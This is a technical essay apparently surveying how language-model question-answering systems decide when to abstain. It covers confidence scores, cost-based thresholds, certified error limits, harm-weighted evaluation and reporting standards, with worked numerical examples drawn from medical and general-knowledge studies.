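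The reference labels came from outlines of abnormal tissue drawn using several types of scan, and some of that tissue may not be visible on the single image given to the model. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be reasonable readings. When Sabbaghziarani and colleagues kept only large abnormalities and clearly separate normal slices, the four models they retested still failed to meet the 5% limit.

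### When wrong answers agree

Sampling avoids the need to trust a number that the model writes, but it assumes that wrong answers vary. Phillips and colleagues tested this with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge, biomedical and medical questions. One model, Qwen3 4B, often gave ten answers with the same meaning, so the entropy was zero for many questions, including ones it got wrong. No threshold can separate answers with identical scores. A probe trained on correctness did give these answers different scores, so the researchers fed the entropy and the probe's output into a second logistic regression. On the general-knowledge questions, the AUROCs were:

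| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe to an uncertainty score generally helps, but their results are more mixed when that score is semantic entropy. Across 12 pairings of model and dataset, entropy alone had the higher AUROC in seven, and the combined score had the better risk-coverage curve in seven. Each test had only about 150 questions, so many of these differences could be chance. The benefit is clearer for operators who can't generate ten samples per question, since adding the probe to token probability raised the AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairings.

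AUROC can mislead the designer of a strict gate, as the results for Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions show. Entropy had a higher AUROC than the combined score (0.811 against 0.791), but a gate based on entropy had to withhold nearly every answer to bring the error rate among answered questions down to 15%. The combined score could reach lower error rates. AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, but a strict gate depends only on the answers ranked most confident, where the entropy scores were tied at zero.

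Retrieving documents can also cause a system to repeat an error. In an example from *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026), a system was asked which pharaoh is honoured by a temple in front of the Osireion, an Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the system retrieved material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and answered "Ramesses II" in all five samples. Every sample used the same wrong material, so more samples would probably have given the same answer.

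Julka measured how common this is with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a system that searched ordinary passages, 59% of wrong answers showed no disagreement across five samples, compared with 42% in a system that also used a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things linked by their relations. Bad retrieval did not cause all of these errors, because a model can also be highly confident in a false claim. A gate that only compares samples can't detect these errors, whatever their cause.

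Julka's alternative for the second system shows an answer only if it passes three checks:

- The five sampled answers vary less than the median for that dataset.
- The retrieved passages don't contradict the answer more often than they support it.
- The graph contains a sufficiently direct path from the things named in the question to those named in the answer.

The gate admitted 86 of 1,117 answers, a coverage of 7.7%, and 79 of the 86 were correct. This gave an accuracy of 91.9% on the admitted answers, compared with 69.7% when the system answered everything. The gate also withheld about 700 correct answers, and only 32% of the answers it withheld were wrong. At the same coverage, a gate that used only the variation among samples reached 81.4% accuracy.

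The comparison with 69.7% overstates the gate's benefit. Of the 86 admitted answers, 48 came from a clinical dataset on which the system was already right 94.6% of the time. A random gate that admitted the same number of answers from each dataset would have been right about 81% of the time, so roughly half of the 22-point gain came from admitting so many answers from an easy dataset. Julka had also tuned the graph check on that dataset. On the other five datasets, 31 of the 38 admitted answers were correct (81.6%), compared with about 64% for random choice with the same mix. The checks therefore do seem to improve accuracy, although 38 answers is a small sample. The graph check also needs a named thing in the answer, so the gate admitted none of the 100 answers to yes-or-no questions.

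### Doubtful answers and unanswerable questions

All of these scores concern whether an answer is correct. A question with a false premise, such as "Why is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?", has no correct direct answer, but a model may still answer it fluently. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether confidence detects such questions. Wagner gave each of five models (2 to 14 billion parameters) up to 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. Wagner then trained classifiers on the token probabilities of the answer and on the hidden state at the end of the question.

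| Input | AUROC, right against wrong answers | AUROC, answerable against unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, had an average confidence on a standardised scale of 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. A threshold strict enough to stop most answers to unanswerable questions would therefore also withhold many correct answers.

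The near-perfect figures for hidden states exaggerate what a probe can do. The unanswerable questions in this dataset tend to be philosophical, and a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test with 1,000 questions people had asked on Reddit, half of them with a false premise. The word classifier fell to 0.59 and the trained probes to between 0.69 and 0.73. Token probabilities scored 0.50 to 0.58, P(True) scored 0.54 to 0.58, and asking the model directly whether the premise was sound scored at most 0.67. The probes still did better than the other methods, but by much less than on the first dataset.

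Instructing a model to challenge false premises can make it challenge sound ones too. Given that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of false premises and 57% of sound ones. When Wagner used the probe to choose which questions got the instruction, the model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones.

A gate can use both signals by setting one threshold for an answerability score and another for a correctness score. With Llama 3.1 8B on the first dataset, this gate showed 12 of 16 correct answers, while a single confidence threshold showed 5 under the same two error limits. A learned score that combined the signals showed 13, so the results support using two signals more than they support using two thresholds. Separate thresholds do, however, let the operator report the two kinds of error separately. All of these figures are imprecise because the test had only 16 correct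 answers.

### Confidence and severity

Neither signal indicates how much damage a wrong answer would do. If only wrong answers cause harm, the chance that an answer is harmful is:

P(harmful) = (1 − p) × h

Here p is the probability that the answer is correct, and h is the probability that it does harm if it is wrong. A perfect confidence score would equal p but give no information about h.

In the invented service from the Gate A example, P(harmful) is 25% × 80% = 20% for medication questions and 31.25% × 8% = 2.5% for general ones. If a calibrated score gives every medication answer 0.75 and every general answer 0.6875, a threshold of 0.7 makes the service answer only the medication questions. Answered accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but answered harm rises from 6% to 20%. A better score would also rank answers within each topic, but a score that tracks only correctness doesn't account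 for a wrong dose being more harmful than a wrong date.

P(harmful) still does not reflect how severe the harm would be. To limit expected damage, the gate would have to multiply P(harmful) by an estimate of severity from another source, such as the topic of the question or a separate classifier.

The same problem affects the brain scans, because Sabbaghziarani and colleagues counted a missed abnormality and a false alarm as one error each. A false alarm may take up a few minutes of a radiologist's time, while a missed tumour can delay treatment. On the healthy volunteers, the model InternVL2.5-8B was wrong on 4.3% of slices, so it met the 5% limit without withholding any answers. On the patients, it missed 58% of the slices with an abnormality. Checking the error limit only on healthy people would not reveal any of these misses.

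## Where should the threshold be set, and can an error limit be guaranteed?

A designer can set the threshold by deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, or by choosing a maximum error rate and using questions with graded answers to find a threshold that meets it.

### The cost rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is more than abstaining earns when:

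p > k / (1 + k)

The threshold is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.75 for k = 3 and 0.9 for k = 9. As an example, take the calibrated model from the previous section, which gave 90% confidence to 50 answers (45 of them correct) and 50% confidence to another 50 (25 correct). Its points would be:

| k | Threshold | Show all 100 answers | Show only the 50 confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 70 − 30 = 40 | 45 − 5 = 40 |
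| 3 | 0.75 | 70 − 90 = −20 | 45 − 15 = 30 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 70 − 270 = −200 | 45 − 45 = 0 |

With k = 1, the less confident answers are exactly at the threshold, so showing them makes no difference on average. With k = 9, the confident answers are at the threshold, so the system would do just as well on average by abstaining on everything.

This is Chow's rule on a different scale. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based model to his 1970 paper. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the system should answer when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8. In the points scheme, abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + k less. The ratio of these losses gives c = 1/(1 + k), so the threshold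 is again k/(1 + k).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding the rule to the tests that developers use to compare models. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. Setting k to t/(1 − t) in the cost rule gives a threshold of t, so the penalties for 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 are 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which doesn't match its formula.)

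Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". This is the same as k = 0, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. They argue that optimising models for such tests encourages guessing. The same team made this case in *Nature* the following year, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

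Kalai and colleagues want the penalty for errors to be stated in the question because a hidden one favours some models arbitrarily. A model that rarely abstains scores best if there is no penalty, while a 9-point penalty favours one that abstains more often. If the penalty is explicit, a single model can adjust to it and do best at every setting. Ideally the penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the application and its users. That objection is stronger for a general test than for a service whose operator knows what people use it for.

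The cost rule also requires scores that are accurate as probabilities, not just a good ranking, because it compares the score with a particular number. If a model gives 99% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, a gate set for k = 9 will show those answers, and they will lose 1 point each on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes do better. In question answering, an operator could similarly set a threshold for each topic.

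### Adding harm and the cost of abstaining

A single penalty treats all errors as equally bad, a simplification that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. In his 1957 work on reading machines, Chow had already given separate weights to different types of error. To include harm in the rule, let r be the probability that the answer does harm, H the extra cost of that harm, and a the cost of abstaining. The gate should show the answer when:

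p − k(1 − p) − rH > −a

In the invented service from the Gate A example, suppose that k = 1, H = 5 and a = 0. The average value of showing an answer is:

| Topic | p | r | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 − 0.25 − 1.00 = −0.50 |
| General | 0.6875 | 0.025 | 0.6875 − 0.3125 − 0.125 = 0.25 |

The service should answer the general questions and abstain on medication. If each answer's correctness score is the p of its topic, no single threshold can achieve this, because the medication answers score higher and any threshold that lets the general answers through also lets them through.

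Because only wrong answers do harm in this example, a separate threshold for each topic would solve the problem. If h is the probability that a wrong answer does harm and abstaining has no penalty, the threshold is (k + hH) / (1 + k + hH). That gives 0.83 for medication, where h is 0.8, and 0.58 for general questions, where h is 0.08. When correct answers can also do harm, as when a stalker asks for someone's address, raising the threshold on p doesn't help, and the gate needs a separate estimate of r.

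The loss from abstaining also varies. If someone has no other source of advice and getting no answer is a loss of 0.6 points for them, showing the medication answer results in the smaller loss. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of the cost model in which the rejection cost c(x) depends on the input x. The operator has to choose H and a, and needs harm labels to estimate r.

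### Certifying an error limit

An operator who can't quantify the harm of an error may still be able to set a limit, such as 5% errors among the answers shown. If the operator runs the model on marked questions and picks the loosest threshold that stays within the limit, the error rate on new questions can still exceed it, because this method favours thresholds that happened to do well on the marked questions. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested the method on models that answer questions about medical images. With a limit of 20%, the error rate on new questions was over the limit in 409 of 778 cases.

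A certified threshold includes a margin for luck. The operator sets aside marked questions, known as a calibration set (though the aim is to choose a threshold, not to make the confidence scores match accuracy), and then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose candidate thresholds before looking at which answers are right.
2. For each candidate, count the calibration answers it would show and the errors among them.
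3. From these two counts, compute an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate exceeds only with a small probability δ, usually 5%.
4. Adjust the bounds for the number of candidates, and use the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit.

Suppose a threshold shows 59 calibration answers and all of them are right. If the true error rate were R, the chance of this would be (1 − R)^59. The bound is the value of R that makes this chance 5%:

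(1 − R)^59 = 0.05, so R = 1 − 0.05^(1/59) ≈ 4.95%

With 58 answers and no errors, the bound would be 5.03%, so 59 is the smallest number that can certify a 5% limit. One error among the 59 raises the bound to 7.8%, and bringing it back to 5% would take 93 answers in total, with no further errors.

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which computes exact probabilities for independent right-or-wrong outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound that adds a margin to the observed error rate:

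observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of answers shown. If 59 answers are shown and all are correct, this bound is 15.9%. Certifying a 5% limit takes 600 answers with no errors.

### Allowing for several thresholds

The 5% chance of a misleading bound applies to a single threshold chosen in advance. An operator who tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes has many more chances to be misled. The standard correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so each of the 100 bounds must hold with 99.95% confidence. The bound for 59 answers with no errors then rises to 12.1%, and certifying a 5% limit takes 149 answers with no errors. The correction is usually stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds show mostly the same answers and their bounds tend to be wrong together.

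The gate in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has two thresholds, so the correction has to account for every pair of candidate values. The paper describes this correction but leaves it out of the main experiments because the uncorrected thresholds controlled the error rate well enough in its tests. The thresholds used in those experiments therefore lack the guarantee that the correction would provide.

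An operator can avoid dividing δ by testing the candidates in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first one that fails. The chosen threshold can then break the limit only if the bound is wrong at the first candidate that is truly too loose, which has a probability of at most δ. The order must begin with a threshold that shows enough answers, because fewer than 59 answers can't pass a 5% limit even if all are correct. The method also works poorly for a model whose most confident answers are its worst, as MedGemma-4B's were on the brain scans, because the strictest threshold fails and testing stops.

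Conformal methods also use marked examples to give guarantees. The usual version produces a set of answers that contains a correct one with a chosen probability, which is little use to a system that must show one answer or none. Conformal risk control is more general and can limit an average loss. But, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out, its standard guarantee requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The guarantee therefore suits total harm (errors as a share of all questions) better than answered harm (errors as a share of answered questions). Loosening the threshold can raise total harm but never lower it, whereas it can lower answered harm if most of the added answers are correct.

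The method in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* controls the error rate among answered questions, but its guarantee is exact only for an infinitely large calibration set. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a guarantee for a finite set, but only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. A gate calibrated on an unlucky set could still exceed the error limit.

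### COIN and CIC

In *COIN* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Duan and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound and choose the loosest threshold for which every stricter threshold also passes. They don't correct for the number of thresholds tested, on the grounds that the error rate typically rises as the threshold loosens. They also assume that calibration questions and future questions are drawn independently from the same source.

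COIN was tested on five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and TriviaQA, which has free-text answers. Each test was run 100 times, with a different random half of the data used to choose the threshold. With an error limit of 15%, the average error rate for Qwen2.5-14B was 14.2% on CommonsenseQA and 12.6% on TriviaQA. On CommonsenseQA, COIN kept 85% of the model's correct answers, compared with 49% for an earlier conformal method. With a limit of 19% it kept all of them, but the model already met that limit without a gate, with an error rate of 16.5%.

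The 85% is what Wang and colleagues call "power", the share of correct answers that the gate shows, rather than coverage. They count power as zero in any trial where the test error exceeded the limit. A power of 85% here implies a coverage of at least about 80%. Counting those trials as zero probably explains why, with the model Vicuna-13B and a limit of 25%, the Hoeffding version had a power of 92% and the Clopper–Pearson version only 79%. Hoeffding's bound is never lower than Clopper–Pearson's, so it can't let more answers through on the same data. But it leaves a wider margin, so fewer trials exceed the limit and score zero.

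*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses the same two bounds in a method called CIC. It proves that the method works for a list of K thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided by K. The experiments instead try every score in the calibration set as a threshold, make no such correction, and keep the loosest threshold that passes, even if a stricter one failed. The proof doesn't cover this procedure, so the results are evidence only about the datasets tested.

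Dong and Shinnou tested seven models on the same two datasets, with semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. They also use the word "power", but for the share of all questions answered, which is coverage. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, the average results for three of the models were:

| Dataset | Model | Error rate without a gate | Coverage at 5% limit | Coverage at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
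| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 99.9% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 93.7% |
| TriviaQA | Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 56.7% | 89.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 86.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 60.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 13.2% |

The choice of bound matters most when the error limit is strict. With Hoeffding's bound and a 5% limit on TriviaQA, six of the seven models had no passing threshold in any of the 100 random splits.

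The 4.1% for Vicuna-13B comes from only 14 splits, because no threshold passed in the other 86. In those 14, the average error rate on the test questions was 5.5%, above the limit. Even with the corrected method, a large share of the thresholds issued in such a case could be bad, because an attempt that finds no threshold counts as a success under the guarantee. If 14 attempts in 100 produce a threshold, 5 of the 14 could exceed the limit without violating a 95% guarantee. An operator should be more wary of a threshold that passes when most other splits of the same data produce none.

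### What the guarantee covers

With a valid correction, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate among the answers shown will stay within the limit over many future questions like those in the calibration set. The limit applies to the average over those answers. If a fifth of the answers shown are about medication, a gate can meet a 10% limit with an error rate of 40% on medication and 2.5% on everything else. Someone who asks about a drug therefore can't infer that their answer has a 90% chance of being right. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the questions change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner.

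The guarantee also depends on how evaluators mark answers. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its similarity score against the reference met a cut-off of 0.6, while Wang and colleagues used 0.7. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 8.8% of the time in Dong and Shinnou's test. In the COIN test, with a limit of 23%, the error rate among accepted answers was 19.1%. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the gap, but a 10% limit under one marking rule is not equivalent to a 10% limit under another.

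Counting related answers as independent can also invalidate a certificate. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had five models answer each question about a medical image and certified one threshold for all of them. When they treated the five answers as independent, they appeared to certify 26.9% coverage with one score on SLAKE, a dataset of questions about scans and X-rays. But the error rate at that threshold was 20.9% on new questions, just over the 20% limit. When they treated each question as a single observation, the certified coverage fell to 6.0%. Even this certificate applies only to new questions about the same images, because SLAKE has about 12 questions per image. When they treated each image as one observation, they could not certify any coverage with any of the nine scores they tested.

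These low figures come partly from requiring one threshold to work for both strong and weak models. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues certified each model separately, the three most accurate could answer 48% to 55% of SLAKE questions within the 20% error limit. They tested 100 candidate thresholds, each at significance level δ/100. Only 1 of 210 certified thresholds exceeded the limit (by 0.3 points), a much better result than for thresholds chosen without a bound. But they could not certify a 5% limit in any of 462 settings.

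More marked questions help, but the operator has to decide how to use them. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared using all the questions to certify a threshold with first using half of them to retrain a probe on medical questions. With 1,000 SLAKE questions, retraining raised the shared threshold's certified coverage from 6.8% to 37.6%. With 500 questions and only Qwen3-VL-8B, whose original probe was already good, retraining reduced certified coverage from 48.7% to 5.1% because too few questions remained for certification.

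### Error limits and harm

A gate that meets an error limit can show a higher share of harmful answers than one that fails it. In the invented service, a gate that shows only the medication answers (25% wrong, 20% harmful) would meet an error limit of 30%, while one that shows only the general answers (31.25% wrong, 2.5% harmful) would not.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues examined how much this matters with real data. They sorted 41 types of question into three levels of potential harm and gave errors at these levels weights of 1, 3 and 9. They then looked for the threshold that would allow the most coverage while keeping the weighted error rate at or below 20%. Coverage was weighted in the same way, so a question at the highest level counted as nine at the lowest. They picked each threshold using the same answers on which they measured it, so the results are best cases and not certificates:

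| Dataset | Score | Coverage, equal weights | Coverage, weights 1, 3 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | Probe (BICR) | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| SLAKE | P(True) | 29.5% | 16.3% |
| SLAKE | Token probability | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| GMAI-MMBench | Probe (BICR) | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| GMAI-MMBench | Token probability | 10.9% | 12.4% |

The weights roughly halved coverage on SLAKE and raised it slightly on GMAI-MMBench, a multiple-choice dataset covering many medical specialties. The effects differed because accuracy on SLAKE fell from 79% on the least harmful type of question to 43% on the most harmful, while on GMAI-MMBench it rose from 38% to 50%, as the models were better at diagnosing disease than at tasks such as judging image quality. A gate that limits errors may therefore limit harm to a greater or lesser extent, and an operator can't tell which without checking.

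Part of the fall on SLAKE comes from how the researchers measured coverage. With the probe, only 5.3% of the answers shown under equal weights were to questions at the highest harm level, compared with 14.9% of all answers. Applying the steep weights without moving the threshold would have reduced coverage from 34.6% to about 28%. The stricter threshold accounts for the rest of the fall, to 19.9%. The harm levels are uncertain, because a language model drafted them and the researchers reviewed them without a clinician.

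An operator can certify a limit on answered harm with the same procedure by counting harmful answers instead of wrong ones. This requires harm labels for the calibration answers, and probably many more answers, because an acceptable harm rate is usually much lower than an acceptable error rate. For example, a limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 answers with no harmful ones, even with only one candidate threshold.

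## What should be reported about a system that sometimes declines to answer?

An evaluator who sums up a system in a single number has to give each abstention a value. Overall accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, treats an abstention like a wrong answer. A hallucination rate calculated over all questions treats it like a correct answer, because neither adds to the rate. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate scores an abstention halfway between a correct answer and a wrong one.

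*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares two imaginary models. The first answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has a lower hallucination rate (0.05% compared with 8%), but the second has higher overall accuracy (72% compared with 4.95%). Neither score measures how well a model chooses which questions to decline. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it is most confident.

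In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the subjects correctly. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, so Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on about 3%. These figures don't show how many of Llama's abstentions prevented an error and how many withheld a correct answer.

Answered accuracy gives abstentions no value because it leaves them out. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, tested whether models could tell from synthetic patient notes if a diagnosis came before a treatment. One gated model answered only 6 of 150 notes and got all six right, for an answered accuracy of 100%. A parallel model without the gate was right on 74% of the notes, so six of its answers picked at random would all be correct about one time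 in six. Andrew does not treat the 100% as a stable estimate and attributes the heavy abstention to a fault in the training labels.

### Averages over the risk-coverage curve

To draw a risk-coverage curve, the evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on. The usual summary is the area under the curve, AURC, which is the average of these rates:

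AURC = ∫ r(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

Here r(c) is the answered error rate at coverage c. A lower AURC is better.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Their alternative, AUGRC, averages the wrong answers shown as a share of all questions instead of answered questions. If the evaluator counts harmful answers instead of wrong ones, AURC averages answered harm and AUGRC averages total harm.

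A test with four answers, one of them wrong, shows the difference:

| Position of the wrong answer | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.521 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| 4 (least confident) | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Moving a wrong answer down one place in the confidence ranking always lowers AUGRC by the same amount. With AURC, moving it from first to second place counts three times as much as moving it from third to fourth. The imbalance is greater in larger tests. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC weights each error by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with lower confidence. An error ranked above 99% of answers has a weight of 4.6, and one in the middle has a weight of 0.69. AUGRC would give these errors weights of 0.99 and 0.5, which are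 their values of G.

As a result, AURC can rank the worse system higher. On a set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found that one method had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking than another, but a worse AURC. A few very confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images caused this. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which three of 13 confidence scores ranked highest on five of six image datasets. They did not test language models, where the effect may be larger or smaller.

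When answers are simply right or wrong, AUGRC depends only on accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the probability that, of two answers picked at random, the first is wrong and has a higher confidence score than the second. For a model with 70% accuracy, AUGRC is 0.15 if the scores are random, 0.087 if their AUROC is 0.8, and 0.045 if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

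AURC's emphasis on confident errors is sometimes appropriate. An operator who plans to show only the most confident tenth of answers, for example, cares mostly about errors in that tenth. But both areas average over coverages that the operator would never use. They are useful for comparing confidence scores in general, but a report on a deployed system should give the rates at its actual threshold. Traub and colleagues also consider these rates the right measure for a particular application.

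### Matched coverage and the random gate

A comparison at matched coverage sets two systems to answer the same share of questions. If one has a fixed rule, such as a word list, the evaluator adjusts the other's threshold until the coverages match. Tied scores can make the result partly arbitrary. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) describes a test in which keeping the 30 most confident of 50 answers gave 100% accuracy. The cut-off fell inside a group of eight answers with the same score, so accuracy could have been as low as 96.7%, depending on which of the eight the software kept.

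The simplest baseline is a random gate, which withholds the same number of answers at random. On average, it doesn't change answered accuracy or answered harm. It still reduces total harm, because the system gives fewer answers. Its rejection precision equals the model's error rate without a gate.

In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose that Gate B withholds the 200 answers with the lowest confidence. It can then be compared with Gate A, which declined every medication question, and with a random gate:

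| | Random gate (average) | Gate A (words) | Gate B (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Correct answers shown | 560 | 550 | 640 |
| Wrong but harmless answers shown | 192 | 230 | 130 |
| Harmful answers shown | 48 | 20 | 30 |
| Answered accuracy | 70% | 68.75% | 80% |
| Answered harm | 6% | 2.5% | 3.75% |
| Total harm | 4.8% | 2% | 3% |
| Withheld correct answers | 140 | 150 | 60 |
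| Rejection precision | 30% | 25% | 70% |

Gate B is better on accuracy and Gate A is better on harm. In 95% of draws, a random gate would show about 42 to 54 harmful answers, so both gates are clearly better than chance at stopping harm. A random gate would also show about 549 to 571 correct answers. Gate A's 550 is within that range, so it is no better than chance at picking out errors.

The choice between Gate A and Gate B depends on how bad a harmful answer is. Suppose, as in the cost rule, that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and a harmful one loses H points more. Gate A then scores 300 − 20H and Gate B scores 480 − 30H, so Gate A is better only if H is above 18. If every abstention has the same penalty, that penalty doesn't affect the comparison, because both gates abstain 200 times.

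Comparison with a random gate can also reveal that something other than abstention lowered the error rate. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe an assistant that searches and reads a research group's own papers. They gave 199 biology questions to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with and without the assistant's tools. With the tools, the answered error rate fell from 0.518 to 0.104, while coverage fell from 0.844 to 0.628. The published rates imply these counts:

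| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 81 | 87 | 6 | 25 |
| Model with tools | 112 | 13 | 68 | 6 |

If a random gate had cut the unaided model's 168 answers to 125, the error rate would have stayed at about 52%. Even a perfect gate would have shown 44 wrong answers along with all 81 correct ones, an error rate of 35%. Abstention alone therefore can't explain the fall to 10%. The number of correct answers rose by 31, and a gate can only withhold answers, so the tools must also have improved some of them. This conflicts with Fischer and colleagues' statement that the tools narrowed the range of questions this model would answer instead of widening the range it got right.

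The last column also matters because when the unaided model left a question unanswered, it had usually stopped without giving a final answer. Counting these cases as abstentions would make the model look more cautious than it was.

### A minimum report

The table lists what a report should contain, using Gate B as the example. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions. The split by severity is invented.

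| Item | Gate B |
|---|---|
| Counts | 1,000 questions; 800 answered; 640 correct, 130 wrong but harmless, 30 harmful |
| Coverage | 80% |
| Answered accuracy | 80% (77.1% to 82.6%) |
| Answered harm | 3.75% (2.6% to 5.3%) |
| Total harm | 3% (2.1% to 4.3%) |
| Severity | 24 minor, 5 needing treatment, 1 life-threatening |
| Withheld correct answers | 60 of the 200 withheld |
| Random gate at 80% coverage | 70% accuracy, 6% answered harm |
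| Unanswerable questions | The same counts and rates, calculated separately |

The counts are the most important thing to report, because readers can calculate any of the rates from them with whatever denominator they need. Severity should also be reported as counts, because readers couldn't tell from a single weighted total whether the harm came from one life-threatening answer or many minor ones.

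A report should also state how the evaluator identified abstentions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) applied two coding rules to the same replies from one model. It classed 20% of them as abstentions under one rule, but only 1% under a stricter rule that required the model to declare that it was abstaining.

If the gate checks finished answers, the software can save the withheld ones so the evaluator can count how many were correct. If the model decides whether to answer, the evaluator can follow *I-CALM* (2026) and ask for a best guess after each abstention. The requested guess may differ from the answer the model would otherwise have given, so the resulting count is only an estimate.

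Omitting the number of correct answers withdrawn can hide a large loss. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a prompt that allowed abstention caused models to withdraw 378 answers in one condition, of which 205 had been wrong and 173 correct. The study's false abstention rate was 0% in this condition, because it covered only questions that the models still answered correctly with the new prompt. The rejection precision, or share of withdrawn answers that were wrong, was 54%. Whether that is good depends on how many of all the answers were wrong, since a random gate would match it if that share were also 54%. Some of the 205 answers marked wrong were near misses, because the marking was strict.

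Intervals for two gates can overlap even when the evidence for a difference is strong. Answered harm for Gate A has an interval of 1.6% to 3.8%, which overlaps Gate B's. But both gates were tested on the same questions, so the evaluator should compare the harmful answers that only one gate showed. If Gate B showed all of Gate A's 20 harmful answers and 10 others, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002). If the two gates showed entirely different harmful answers, 20 against 30 could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Publishing the result for each question lets readers check which harmful answers the gates share.

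### Making and checking harm labels

Harm labels should start from a written rule with examples, including borderline ones. At least two people should apply the rule independently, without knowing which system wrote an answer or whether the gate showed it. The evaluator should report how often they agreed, and a third person should settle the disagreements. The raters have to label withheld answers too, so the evaluator can calculate how much harm a random gate would have let through. If the questions are medical, the raters need enough clinical knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer that sounds sensible.

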